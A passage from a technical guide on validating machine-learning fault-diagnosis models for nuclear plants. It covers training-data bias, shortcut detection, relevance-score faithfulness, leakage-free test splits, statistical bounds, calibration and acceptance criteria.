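Every run starts at 100% power with nothing wrong, which leaves out start-up and low power. Conditions also vary at full power, because the reactor core ages between refuellings, the temperature of the cooling water follows the seasons, and operators switch between duty and standby pumps. If all the runs started from one saved state, the model was trained on only one version of a healthy plant. On a hot day, warm cooling water weakens the vacuum in the condenser, which turns used steam back into water. The model could misclassify this as the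 loss of condenser vacuum on its list. The 300 normal runs would not prevent this error if they came from the same saved state.

One advantage of the uniform start is that the model cannot use starting power to predict the label. If a developer later added low-power runs for only a few events, the model could use low power as a clue to those events. To avoid this, the developer should give every event the same spread of starting states.

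### Class sizes, timing and labels

Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, measured the effect of uneven classes on real data from the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. They trained six types of model to recognise waterbox fouling, in which grass and debris from the river block the flow of cooling water to the condenser. They then changed the ratio of healthy to fouled readings in the training data. The figures below are median recall, the share of fouled readings that the models found:

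| Type of model | Equal numbers | Five healthy readings for each fouled one |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian Bayes | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The decision tree labelled every reading healthy. On test data with the same five-to-one ratio, it would still have been right 83% of the time, so validators need the result for each label. The neural network performed best, but it still missed 18% of the fouled readings, up from 3%.

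In the running example, 32 of the 34 sub-procedures have 300 runs each, and the other two have 260 and 30. The shortage at 260 is harmless. But the 30 runs must cover the whole range of fault sizes and start times, so many intermediate versions of that fault are untested. If that sub-procedure is the only one in its procedure, the first network had to learn the entire procedure from fewer than 30 runs.

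The first stage has a less obvious imbalance because it learns procedures instead of sub-procedures. Four procedures have three sub-procedures each, and so about 900 runs each, while eight have one sub-procedure and about 300 runs. This could bias the network towards the larger procedures when the symptoms are ambiguous. In all three misdiagnoses that Kim and colleagues show as examples, the wrong procedure has more sub-procedures than the right one, and so almost certainly more training runs. Three cases are weak evidence, but a validator could easily check the other misdiagnoses. The balance between normal and abnormal runs also differs greatly from real operation, where nearly every minute is normal.

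Kim and colleagues handled the timing of the faults better. They varied when each malfunction began, so the model could not simply learn a fixed start time. But each recording lasts only 60 seconds, so the training data include no event that has been developing for ten minutes, such as a slow leak that the crew notices late, and none in which the crew has already started to respond.

The length of a recording also determines which signals a model can learn from. *Post-hoc Interpretability Based Parameter Selection for Data Oriented Nuclear Reactor Accident Diagnosis* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2022) uses 346 simulated loss-of-coolant accidents in the HPR1000, a Chinese reactor, each recorded for 100 seconds. Of 38 signals, the level in the safety injection tanks, which hold water for cooling the core, was the most important overall. For small breaks, however, the tanks did not start injecting within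 the recorded time, so their level contributed nothing to the diagnosis. An overall ranking can therefore be wrong for a whole class of accidents, and the validator should ask for separate rankings by event and fault size.

Label errors are rare in simulated data because the script that injects the fault also supplies the label. But one fault can fit two labels. In the running example, one label is for a reactor coolant pump that loses its cooling water, and others are for faults in the system that supplies this water. A large leak in that system could produce both conditions. The test would then count one answer as wrong, even though operators might have good reason to open either procedure.

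Real plant data have worse problems. Walker and colleagues used maintenance work orders to estimate when faults occurred. A work order records when staff reported or repaired a fault, which may be days after it began. Readings taken in between can be labeled "healthy" even though a fault such as fouling had already started, so a model's correct early detection would be counted as a false alarm.

### Discarded runs and simulator artefacts

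Kim and colleagues removed runs in which an alarm sounded but the reactor tripped within a minute, and runs in which nothing changed and no alarm sounded for a minute.

The first group is the fastest events, such as a large valve failure that quickly disrupts the flow of steam or feedwater. Leaving them out is defensible because operators switch to the emergency procedures after a trip. But the model would already be running in the seconds before the trip, and nobody knows what it would display. The validator should run the model on these events up to the trip.

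The second group contains the slowest events, such as a very small leak in a steam generator tube. A model might help most with these, because the crew has plenty of time to act once somebody notices the problem. With both groups missing, the reported accuracy applies only to faults that show within a minute but don't trip the reactor.

The number of discarded runs for each event also matters, because if an event lost half its runs, the rest cover a narrower range of fault sizes than the label suggests. Discarded runs may explain why the sub-procedure with 30 runs has so few, since Kim and colleagues attribute the shortage to the simulator.

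Simulator artefacts are harder to rule out. The model takes in all 2,829 recorded variables, and a simulator can calculate quantities that no instrument in the plant measures. One example is the true position of a valve, which the control panel at Three Mile Island did not show. A model that learned from the true position would easily diagnose a stuck valve in the simulator but would not have this input in the plant. Simulated signals can also be free of noise, which would let a network use changes too small for a real instrument to detect.

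### How a shortcut came to light in a metal press

The audit shows where a shortcut could exist, but confirming that the trained model uses it requires experiments on the model. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-documented example from a factory. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise defective production runs from the sensor curve of a high-speed metal press.

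The press ran at different speeds, for example 80 or 225 strokes a minute. Speed did not affect the quality of the parts, but it changed the friction and forces in the press and therefore the shape of the curve. The training data did not include normal and defective runs at the same speed, so the network could label a run by its speed without learning what a defect looks like.

The network trained on the biased data was right 99% of the time on that data, but only 66% of the time on test data where the shortcut did not work. Guessing would have scored 50%. When the team trained the same type of network on data with matched speeds, it scored 95% on the test, so the problem came from the data and not the network's design. The first network would probably have scored close to 99% on a held-out test drawn from the biased data, and the team would not have detected the bias from that score.

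Kraus and colleagues used integrated gradients to find out which parts of the curve the network relied on. This method moves the input step by step from a neutral baseline to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part. The network relied mainly on two stretches in the middle of the curve, which an engineer had marked as varying with speed. When the team trained the network to ignore both stretches, it relied on other parts that it should not have used, so the search for shortcuts should continue after one is found.

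A diagnosis model could pick up the same kind of shortcut if, for example, a developer simulated pump trips only at full power and valve faults only at 80% power. Validators cannot yet rely on a standard tool to catch this. *Right on Time* notes that shortcuts in time series have received little study, and *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that there was no earlier method for finding shortcuts at single points in time using only the training data and training process.

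### Removing, swapping and changing signals

The most direct experiment is to remove a signal. The validator picks a run that the model diagnoses correctly, replaces one signal with a neutral value and runs the model again. If the probability the model assigns to the correct event falls sharply, the model depended on that signal. When the signal has no physical link to the event, this dependence suggests that the model learned a shortcut.

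The result depends heavily on the neutral value. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025), from the same UNIST laboratory as the running example, replaces each signal with its value in a healthy plant at the same second. This shows how much the signal's departure from normal mattered to the diagnosis.

*Study on Quantitative Comparison between Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues at KAERI, 2023) compared four other replacements for input values: a random number, zero, one, and one minus the original value. The results varied widely on a network that distinguished five versions of a tube rupture or steam line break. The team reasoned that replacing every input with a neutral value should leave the network completely uncertain, with a probability of 20% for each of the five accidents. Only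 zero moved the network's output in that direction. Zero will not always be the best choice, because its meaning depends on how the developer scaled the data.

Many plant signals carry the same information. When Li and colleagues cut their inputs from 38 signals to 15 and retrained the model, accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. Removing one signal may therefore have no effect even if the model was using it, so removing all the signals from one system together is safer. In the running example, the validator would have to do this before the compression step, because each of the 20 components mixes all 2,829 signals.

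Swapping signals between simulator runs gives stronger evidence. If the signals from one cooling system look suspicious, the validator copies them from a run of event B into a run of event A. If the diagnosis changes from A to B, those signals alone were enough to decide it. However, the combined data may be physically impossible, and a network can behave erratically on such inputs, so a surprising result needs a new simulator run to confirm it.

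The validator can also change features that should not affect the diagnosis. For example, the validator can start the fault a few seconds later, add noise within the accuracy of the instruments, or raise the temperature of the spent fuel pool by one degree during a turbine fault. Every change of label is then a failure that the validator can count.

It isn't always clear whether a feature is relevant. Walker and colleagues gave their models the week of the year as an input, along with the age of the pump and motor, to account for seasonal and long-term effects. River debris may well be seasonal, so the week could be useful. But a model that relied on it too heavily would predict fouling from the time of year rather than from the pump's readings. Changing only the week would show how heavily the model relies on it.

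### Relevance scores

Removing thousands of signals one by one for every run takes a long time. Relevance scores estimate how much each input signal contributed to one diagnosis, so the validator can test the highest-scoring signals first.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output for the chosen event and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until each input has a share. The basic rule is

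*R*ⱼ = Σᵢ [*a*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ / (Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖᵢ + ε)] × *R*ᵢ

Here *a*ⱼ is the value of unit *j* in the lower layer, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit *i* in the layer above, and *R*ᵢ is the relevance that unit *i* has already received. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below it according to how much each one contributed.

In an invented example, a network has diagnosed a tube rupture. It has two inputs, radiation in the secondary loop and flow in the essential service water system, which carries heat away from safety equipment. Both inputs have the value 1. The layer above has two units, which have received relevances of 6 and 2. Radiation connects to these units with weights of 3 and 1, and service water flow connects to both with a weight of 1. Leaving out ε, the scores are:

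- radiation: (3/4 × 6) + (1/2 × 2) = 5.5
- service water flow: (1/4 × 6) + (1/2 × 2) = 2.5

The scores add up to 8, the total that the two units had to pass on. Radiation is the right signal for a tube rupture. The score of 2.5 for service water flow needs investigation, because a broken steam generator tube has no obvious effect on that flow.

Scores can also be negative. If the weight from service water flow to the first unit were −1, that unit would pass 9 to radiation and −3 to service water flow, meaning that the flow counted against the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues use a version of the rule that keeps only positive contributions, so that operators do not see conflicting information. It would give all 6 to radiation and none to service water flow. A validator should ask for the signed scores as well, because a signal that wrongly counts against the right diagnosis can also cause a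 misdiagnosis.

The formula covers ordinary layers, but the gates in the running example's recurrent networks multiply two values together, so they need an additional rule. An analyst would also have to trace the scores for the 20 components back through the compression step to get scores for the original signals.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) does not need the network's weights. It hides different combinations of signals and measures how the output changes. A signal's score is its average effect over all the orders in which the signals could be added. In another invented example, a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 with both of its signals hidden, 0.5 with pressure alone, 0.8 with radiation alone and 0.9 with both. Pressure adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2. Radiation adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score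 is 0.5. The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

With 2,829 signals, there are far too many combinations to try them all, so programs estimate the scores from a sample. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) suggests checking whether the estimates add up to the model's output and whether they stay similar after a small change in the input. In that work, the scores were stable for fault detection models but highly sensitive to small changes for a neural network that dealt with energy. The scores for a diagnosis are of little use as evidence if they change completely when a pressure reading moves by 0.1%.

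### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to an engineer and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. An explanation can have either property without the other. In *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, Li and Groth (2026) argue that two models can give the same correct diagnosis even though one follows the physics and the other exploits a shortcut or an artefact of the operating mode. If an explanation highlights familiar signals, a validator still doesn't know which kind of model produced the diagnosis.

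Some published studies check only whether a model's explanation is plausible. Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, applied SHAP to a network that classified loss-of-coolant accidents as small, medium or large. Steam generator pressure ranked highest, and they accepted this because it agreed with their engineering understanding. They did not report removing the signal to see whether the diagnoses changed. Such agreement is weak evidence against bias, because an expert can often find a physical reason for whichever signal ranks first.

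A deletion test directly checks whether relevance scores are faithful to the model. The validator removes signals one by one, from the highest relevance score to the lowest, and records how quickly the model's performance falls. If the scores are faithful, it should fall quickly. Shin and colleagues removed up to ten of the 391 signals in their model and calculated the area under the performance curve, where a lower area is better. LRP was more faithful than two other methods, with an area of 9.38 compared with 9.60 and 9.96. But an area of 10 would mean no loss of performance, so removing even the signals that LRP ranked highest made little difference. Either the model based its diagnosis on many redundant signals, or LRP ranked some important signals too low.

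Kim, Ryu and colleagues applied integrated gradients, LRP, gradient SHAP and DeepLift to their accident classifier. The four methods produced very different scores for the same signal in the same run. In a deletion test on 500 correctly diagnosed cases, integrated gradients did best when zero replaced the deleted inputs. As a baseline, the team also removed inputs in random order, which had almost no effect. They warn that another method might do best on another model, and that the test only ranks the methods against each other, so the top-ranked method could still give poor explanations.

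Explanation methods sometimes fail to give an explanation. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour near one input. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), which concerns faults in electrical power signals, LIME gave every part of the signal a score of zero in 86 of 150 cases. The settings probably contributed to this. A validator who looked only at the average scores might not notice the all-zero cases.

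A good way to test the whole procedure is to plant a shortcut in the training data. The validator adds an artificial pattern to all the training runs of one event, trains a copy of the model and checks whether the relevance scores reveal the pattern. Kraus and colleagues planted such patterns in several public datasets. On one fault-detection dataset, the network reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy on clean test data fell from 99% to 74%. If an explanation method misses a planted shortcut, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the model has none.

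### Why validators need the unfiltered scores

Shin and colleagues mainly wanted to make explanations easier for operators to understand. They trained a network on 15 abnormal events and the normal state, using the same type of simulator as the running example, and calculated LRP scores for its diagnoses. They then removed every part of the explanation that did not fit a physical model of the plant.

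The physical model uses multilevel flow modelling, which represents a plant as a network of mass and energy flows. It covers 30 systems and components. For each event, the software traces the paths by which the fault could affect other parts of the plant. The filter scores each component by its highest-scoring signal, adds up the scores along each path, and picks the path with the highest total. The operator sees only the components on that path.

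The filter changed the explanation in all three of the team's case studies. These are the three main components before and after filtering:

| Event | LRP scores alone | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tube leak | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressurizer |
| Loss of seal water to a primary pump | Reactor, its coolant pump, the system that dries and reheats steam | Reactor, its coolant pump, the volume control tank |
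| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

The filtered lists make more sense and may well help operators, though only trials with crews can show that. The important item for a validator is the essential service water system, which is in the unfiltered lists for two unrelated events. Shin and colleagues accept that it may have been relevant to the model's diagnosis of the condenser fault, but they removed it because it does not directly cool the condenser and could confuse operators. A signal that influences the model without a clear physical reason may be a shortcut.

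It is also possible that the system responds to these faults through a real connection that the flow model omits, or that LRP assigned the score wrongly. A validator could investigate by replacing the system's six signals with healthy values in every test run. If the diagnoses stay the same, the model probably does not depend on these signals. If many diagnoses change, the validator could then compare the signals across events in the seconds before each fault begins. Differences at that point would indicate an artefact of how the developer produced the runs.

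The filter has two further weaknesses. It adds up scores along each path, so it tends to favour paths with more components. It also considers only paths that belong to the event the model has diagnosed. After a misdiagnosis, it would present a physically consistent explanation for the wrong event, which could make the error more convincing. Li and Groth describe the filter as a promising way to connect explanations with physical processes, but it can only make explanations more plausible, not more faithful.

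The developer should therefore save the raw scores for every test run, with their signs and before any rescaling, and give them to the validator. Operators' displays can still show the filtered version.

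## Designing the accuracy test and reading its result

A held-out test measures the model on runs that its developer did not use to train or tune it. Developers usually divide their runs into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a tuning set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for measuring the finished model once. (Machine-learning papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which has little to do with validating a model for a plant.) The measured accuracy depends heavily on how the developer divided the runs and how many of them were independent.

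### Splitting by run

Many developers cut each run into short, overlapping windows and treat every window as a separate example. If they split the windows at random between the training and test sets, most test windows have a near-copy in the training set, and the model can score well by memorizing it. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during development.

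Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured how the way data are split affects accuracy, using vibration data from a bearing that ran until it failed. Their network classified how far the wear had progressed. When they divided windows of the recording randomly between training and test sets, it was right 99.9% of the time. When they cut the recording into 44 separate blocks and kept each block in one set, average accuracy fell to 30%, about what guessing among three classes would give. The stricter split left only 368 windows for training, so a shortage of data explains part of the drop. Even so, the 99.9% did not measure how the network would perform on new data.

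The order of their steps is worth copying. They divided the recording into blocks first, then made windows within each block. They calculated the signal scaling from the training data alone and balanced the classes only in that data. For a diagnosis model, each block should be a whole run, because smaller blocks can still leak information between the training and test sets. In the engine data that Shamim and colleagues also used, 137 blocks came from 100 engines, so parts of the same engine's history almost certainly ended up in both sets.

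In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on data from 48 artificial bearings. Each sample had three features that weakly indicated a fault and 48 that only identified the bearing. No classifier could exceed 90.3% on new bearings, yet two classifiers beat that limit when the test samples came from bearings in the training set. This overlap also reversed their ranking, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the worse classifier. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one gave no details. Even a split by operating condition can put the same bearing in both the training and test sets.

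Nuclear studies have similar problems. In *Research on fault diagnosis of nuclear power one-two circuit*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated 16 faults at three power levels for 20 minutes each and turned each second of data into an image, producing 57,600 images from only 48 runs. They split the data 8:1:1. Splitting by run would have left about five runs for the test, too few to cover 16 faults, so they probably split by image. Most test images would then have had training images from one second before and one second after. *MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors* takes its training, tuning and test data from a single 3,000-second simulation.

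Leakage can also happen through tuning. In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a search program to choose their network's settings by accuracy on the test data, so the 98.8% they report is probably too high. A validator should check every step that learns from data for leakage. In the running example, that includes the compression step, whose 20 components should come from the training runs alone.

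### Splitting by region of the fault space

Splitting the data by run is not enough if the runs are nearly identical. Simulated faults can vary in size, start time and the state of the plant when they begin, which together make up the fault space. A random split scatters test runs among training runs throughout this space, so it measures only how well the model interpolates. To find out how the model handles conditions missing from its training data, the developer has to reserve whole regions of the space for testing, such as the smallest leaks or every run that starts at half power.

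*Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients* (2026) has a good design for an accuracy test, which it applies to a model that predicts how a power grid behaves after a fault. It uses three tests of 200 cases each. The first uses faults on four lines that never had a fault in training. The second includes 41 cases from a heavily loaded grid, a state missing from the training data. The third is an ordinary random split, used as a control. If the model fails on heavy loads in the second test but not in the third, the missing training data caused the failure. The researchers also fixed the rule for choosing the second split before seeing any results, so they could not pick a favourable one.

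Accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar faults. In *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025), which also concerns power grids, the squared errors of two recurrent networks rose about 13-fold and 30-fold on unfamiliar, more severe faults. The error of the paper's own model hardly changed, so validators have to test each model rather than assume a typical drop.

It also helps to measure how far each test run lies from the nearest training run of the same event. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a network that predicts the course of accidents. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the network's error tended to rise with distance from the training data. A test is too easy if its runs lie much closer to the training data than real accidents at the plant are likely to.

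Leaving a region out of the training data also gives the model less variety to learn from, and that alone can lower its accuracy. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. A developer can do the same by simulating new runs in regions missing from the model's training data.

### The running example's test

Kim and colleagues divided the range of each malfunction into fine steps and combined these with different timings and switching conditions. They held out every fifth run of each sub-procedure, up to the 300th. This gave 1,978 test runs: 60 for each of 32 sub-procedures, 52 for the one with 260 runs and six for the one with 30.

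The data are split by run, so no recording appears in both the training and test sets. But most test runs are probably very similar to training runs. If a fault varied only in size, in 300 equal steps, each test run would differ from its neighbours by about a third of 1% of the range. All but the 300th would fall between two training runs.

The start times complicate this. Suppose the script went through 30 leak sizes and used ten start times for each. Every fifth run would have either the fifth or the tenth start time. All 30 sizes would be in the training set, so the test would show only how the model handles two unfamiliar start times. If the script instead used ten sizes for each of 30 start times, the test would contain only the fifth size and the largest. The validator needs the table of runs to find out which pattern applies. Choosing the test runs at random would have made this check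 unnecessary.

The GRU version misdiagnosed 33 of the 1,978 runs (1.67%) and the LSTM version 16 (0.81%). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1.2% to 2.3% and 0.5% to 1.3%. Because the test runs closely resemble the training runs, the errors probably come more from events that share symptoms, or from imperfect training, than from unfamiliar fault sizes.

The LSTM did better than the GRU in the final test, but retraining them could reverse the order. During development, Kim and colleagues trained the first stage five times, each time checking it on a different fifth of the training runs. Four of the GRU models were right at least 99.7% of the time, but the fifth was right only 95.4% of the time. The gap between the best and worst GRU is more than five times the gap between the GRU and the LSTM in the final test. A validator should therefore ask for results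 from several trainings and a list of the runs each model got wrong.

The test also contained no normal runs, because all 300 went into the training set. It therefore gives no false-alarm rate.

The developer could split the existing runs by fault severity, without new simulations. One copy of the model would be trained without the smallest and largest fifths of each fault's severity range, and another without the middle fifth. Each copy would then be tested on the runs left out of its training. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the similarity between the original test and training runs would matter little. If it fell sharply for small faults, the model would need strong symptoms to work, and the developer would have to include that limit in the statement of use.

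These data cannot be split by starting state because every run starts at full power. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) mentions earlier work in which networks trained at a single power level generalised poorly to others, so new runs at other power levels would be worthwhile.

### How many runs a claim needs

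A perfect score does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate for an event is *p*, the chance of getting *n* independent runs all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Independent runs without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
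|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For most sub-procedures in the running example, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 5%. For the sub-procedure with six test runs, a perfect score would show almost nothing. Pooling all 1,978 runs gives a more precise figure, but it is an average over events and can look good even if the model often misses one of them.

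Each bound holds with 95% confidence on its own, but with 34 sub-procedures, a few of the bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the validator can divide the 5% chance of a wrong bound by 34, which raises the bound for 60 error-free runs from 4.9% to 10.3%. A single error also raises the number of runs needed to show an error rate below 0.1%, from 2,995 to about 4,740.

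Getting independent runs is harder than finding enough simulator time. Error-free tests of 2,995 one-minute runs for each of 34 sub-procedures would take about ten weeks on one simulator at normal speed. A script can produce any number of runs by making its steps finer, but each extra run then adds less information. If neighbouring runs succeed or fail in groups of five, 60 runs give only as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 4.9% to 22%. It is better to draw the fault size, timing and starting state of each run at random from the range expected in use. Even then, the error rate in the plant could exceed the bound, which applies only to the simulator.

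### The evidence behind recent accuracy figures

Many published accuracies come from fewer independent runs than their precision suggests. *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis in Nuclear Power Plants Utilizing CNN-Based Bi-LSTM Models* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% accuracy for four types of accident and 93.48% for a fifth. The lower figure is for a loss of feedwater in the results table but for a station blackout, a total loss of AC power, in the conclusion. The paper does not state the number of tests, but 43 correct answers out of 46 would give 93.48%. Stefenon and Yow trained a network to recognise a faulty sensor in an otherwise healthy plant. With ten samples, they report an average accuracy of 96.7% from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

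The last column below shows what a perfect score on the same number of tests could have proved, if the tests had been independent.

| Work | Reported accuracy | Likely number of tests | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 98.3% (GRU), 99.2% (LSTM) | 60 runs for most sub-procedures | 4.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Above 95% on average for six faults | 1 run per fault, had they held out one power level | 95% |
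| Fang and colleagues | 98.8% | About 4 runs per accident, if they split by run | 53% |
| Xie and colleagues | 100% for four accidents | 46 per accident, if all had as many as the fifth | 6.3% |
| Stefenon and Yow | 96.7% | 10 samples | 26% |

Fang and colleagues had 17,200 windows for each type of accident, but all of them came from 20 rupture sizes. The tests can't show whether the models are better than these bounds suggest.

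Such figures are also a poor basis for choosing between models. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, decline to claim that their accident detector beats published neural networks, because the tests differ too much. To compare two models, a plant has to test both on the same new runs.

### Base rates and false alarms

An accuracy figure also depends on how often each event appears in the test. Suppose an event makes up 1% of real cases. The model recognises it 99% of the time and mistakes 1% of other cases for it. In 10,000 cases:

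- the event occurs 100 times, and the model names it 99 times
- something else occurs 9,900 times, and the model names the event 99 times

Half of the model's diagnoses of this event are wrong, although it is right in 99% of all cases. In a test with equal numbers of the event and other cases, 99% of the same diagnoses would be right. In general, the share of correct diagnoses is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

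where *b* is the base rate (the event's share of real cases), *s* is the share of its cases that the model recognises, and *f* is the share of other cases that it mistakes for the event. Raising *s* to 100% would barely help here. Cutting *f* to 0.1% would make 91% of the diagnoses correct, but showing such a low rate takes about 3,000 error-free runs of other events.

Base rates can come from the event records of the plant and similar plants. For events that have rarely occurred, the validator can repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate of the base rate.

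The problem is worst when the model runs continuously in a healthy plant. Ohemeng and Sheldon set their detector to a false-alarm rate of 1% and measured 0.98%. Their data have one reading every ten seconds, so at that rate the detector would raise about 85 false alarms a day, though many might come in clusters. The estimate is also weak because they had only 302 normal readings, about 50 minutes of operation. However many of those readings they tested, a rate of 0.98% means at most two false alarms.

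If the display shows a diagnosis only after an ordinary plant alarm, operators never see most of these false alarms. The relevant base rates are then how often each event, or no fault at all, is present when an alarm sounds.

### Checking the model's probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that of all diagnoses given at 90%, about 90% are correct. To check this, the validator groups the test diagnoses by their stated probability. Here is an invented example with 1,000 diagnoses:

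| Stated probability | Diagnoses | Average stated probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 40 | 68% | 55% |
| 80–95% | 160 | 90% | 82.5% |
| 95–100% | 800 | 99% | 97% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of diagnoses. Here it is (0.04 × 13) + (0.16 × 7.5) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.3 percentage points. Even with an average gap this small, the top group contains 24 errors instead of the expected eight. Operators are most likely to trust the diagnoses in this group, so the validator should look at it separately. It also needs the most data. In the running example, the LSTM made only 16 errors in total, too few for the validator to learn much about calibration near 100%.

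Temperature scaling corrects for a model's overconfidence by dividing every score by the same number before the softmax step. In the earlier example with scores of 6, 2 and 1, dividing by 2 lowers the leading class's probability from 0.976 to 0.82. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer should choose the divisor on the tuning runs, because choosing it on the test runs would be another leak.

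Base rates also affect calibration. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of two faults might give the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. If the second fault is 20 times as common in the plant, the odds change from 0.9 : 0.1 to 0.9 : 2, and the first fault's probability falls to 31%. The developer can build this correction into the model, but it ranks rare events lower, including dangerous ones. The fault shown first should therefore also depend on the harm that each error could do.

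### Weighting errors by their consequences

A confusion matrix has one row for each true event and one column for each diagnosis, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. Unlike a single accuracy figure, it shows which events a model confuses. The most common error among the simpler networks that Fang and colleagues tested was diagnosing a tube rupture as a loss of coolant. The error is understandable, but it matters because in a tube rupture the water can bypass the containment building.

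To include consequences, operators and safety analysts can give each kind of error a cost. They should consider what the first steps of the wrong procedure would do, whether its entry conditions would expose the mistake, and how much time would be left. In this invented example, the costs have no unit and only their ratios matter:

| True condition | Diagnosed as tube leak | Diagnosed as charging fault | Diagnosed as normal |
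|---|---|---|---|
| Tube leak | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Charging fault | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average penalty per case is the sum, over every type of error, of base rate × error rate × penalty. Suppose that after an alarm, 10% of cases are tube leaks, 40% are charging faults and 50% are normal. Labelling a tube leak as normal has a penalty of 100, and labelling a normal case as a charging fault has a penalty of 1. Model A's only error is to label 2% of tube leaks as normal, while Model B's is to label 6% of normal cases as charging faults. Model A is right more often, in 99.8% of cases compared with 97%, but its average penalty is 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 × 0.06 × 1 = 0.03 for Model B.

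The penalties assigned to different misdiagnoses are judgements, so the validator should try several plausible sets and see whether the conclusion changes. Many correct diagnoses can also offset a dangerous error in an average, so the most serious misdiagnoses need their own limits.

### Time to a correct and stable diagnosis

A diagnosis is useful only if it arrives early enough and then stays the same. A good measure is the time after which the model's answer stays correct until the end of the run. If the model names the correct procedure at 4 seconds, switches to a wrong one at 9, and returns to the correct one at 15 and keeps it, the time is 15 seconds. The validator should report the median, the slowest 5%, and the share of runs that never reach a stable correct answer.

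A model's accuracy can be much higher at the end of a run than when operators need the diagnosis. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a network that was right 99.88% of the time at the end but 97.1% of the time within 100 seconds of the fault, when its error rate was about 24 times as high. Kim and colleagues give one accuracy figure for their 60-second runs, which does not show how soon the diagnoses became correct.

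The time limit should come from the crew's task. In the earlier illustration, operators needed six minutes to find the right procedure on their own and two to check the model's suggestion, so the model has to be right within four minutes to save any time. A developer can make the display steadier by showing a diagnosis only after the model has given it continuously for, say, ten seconds. This rule delays every correct diagnosis by ten seconds, so the test should apply it exactly as the plant would.

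### Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance

The developer and the plant should agree on the acceptance criteria before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise it is tempting to choose whichever measure the model happens to pass. These invented criteria could apply to a model like the running example:

| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Errors in each sub-procedure | At most 4 in 915 new runs, for an upper bound of 1% |
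| Tube leaks diagnosed as normal | None in 3,000 runs |
| False diagnoses in a healthy plant | None in 90 days of simulated operation, for an upper bound of one in 30 days |
| Time | Correct and stable within 60 seconds of the first alarm in 95% of runs |
| Calibration | At least 97% correct among diagnoses given at 98% or more |
| Fault sizes left out of training | Error rate at most twice that for familiar sizes |

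The first criterion allows up to four errors in 915 runs because, if it allowed none, good models would usually fail at least one of the 34 sub-procedures, and everyone would be under pressure to explain the errors away. A test of 300 runs with no errors would give the same 1% bound in a third of the simulator time. But a model with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 runs, and almost no chance of passing for all 34 sub-procedures. With up to four errors allowed in 915 runs, the same model would pass all 34 about 92% of the time.

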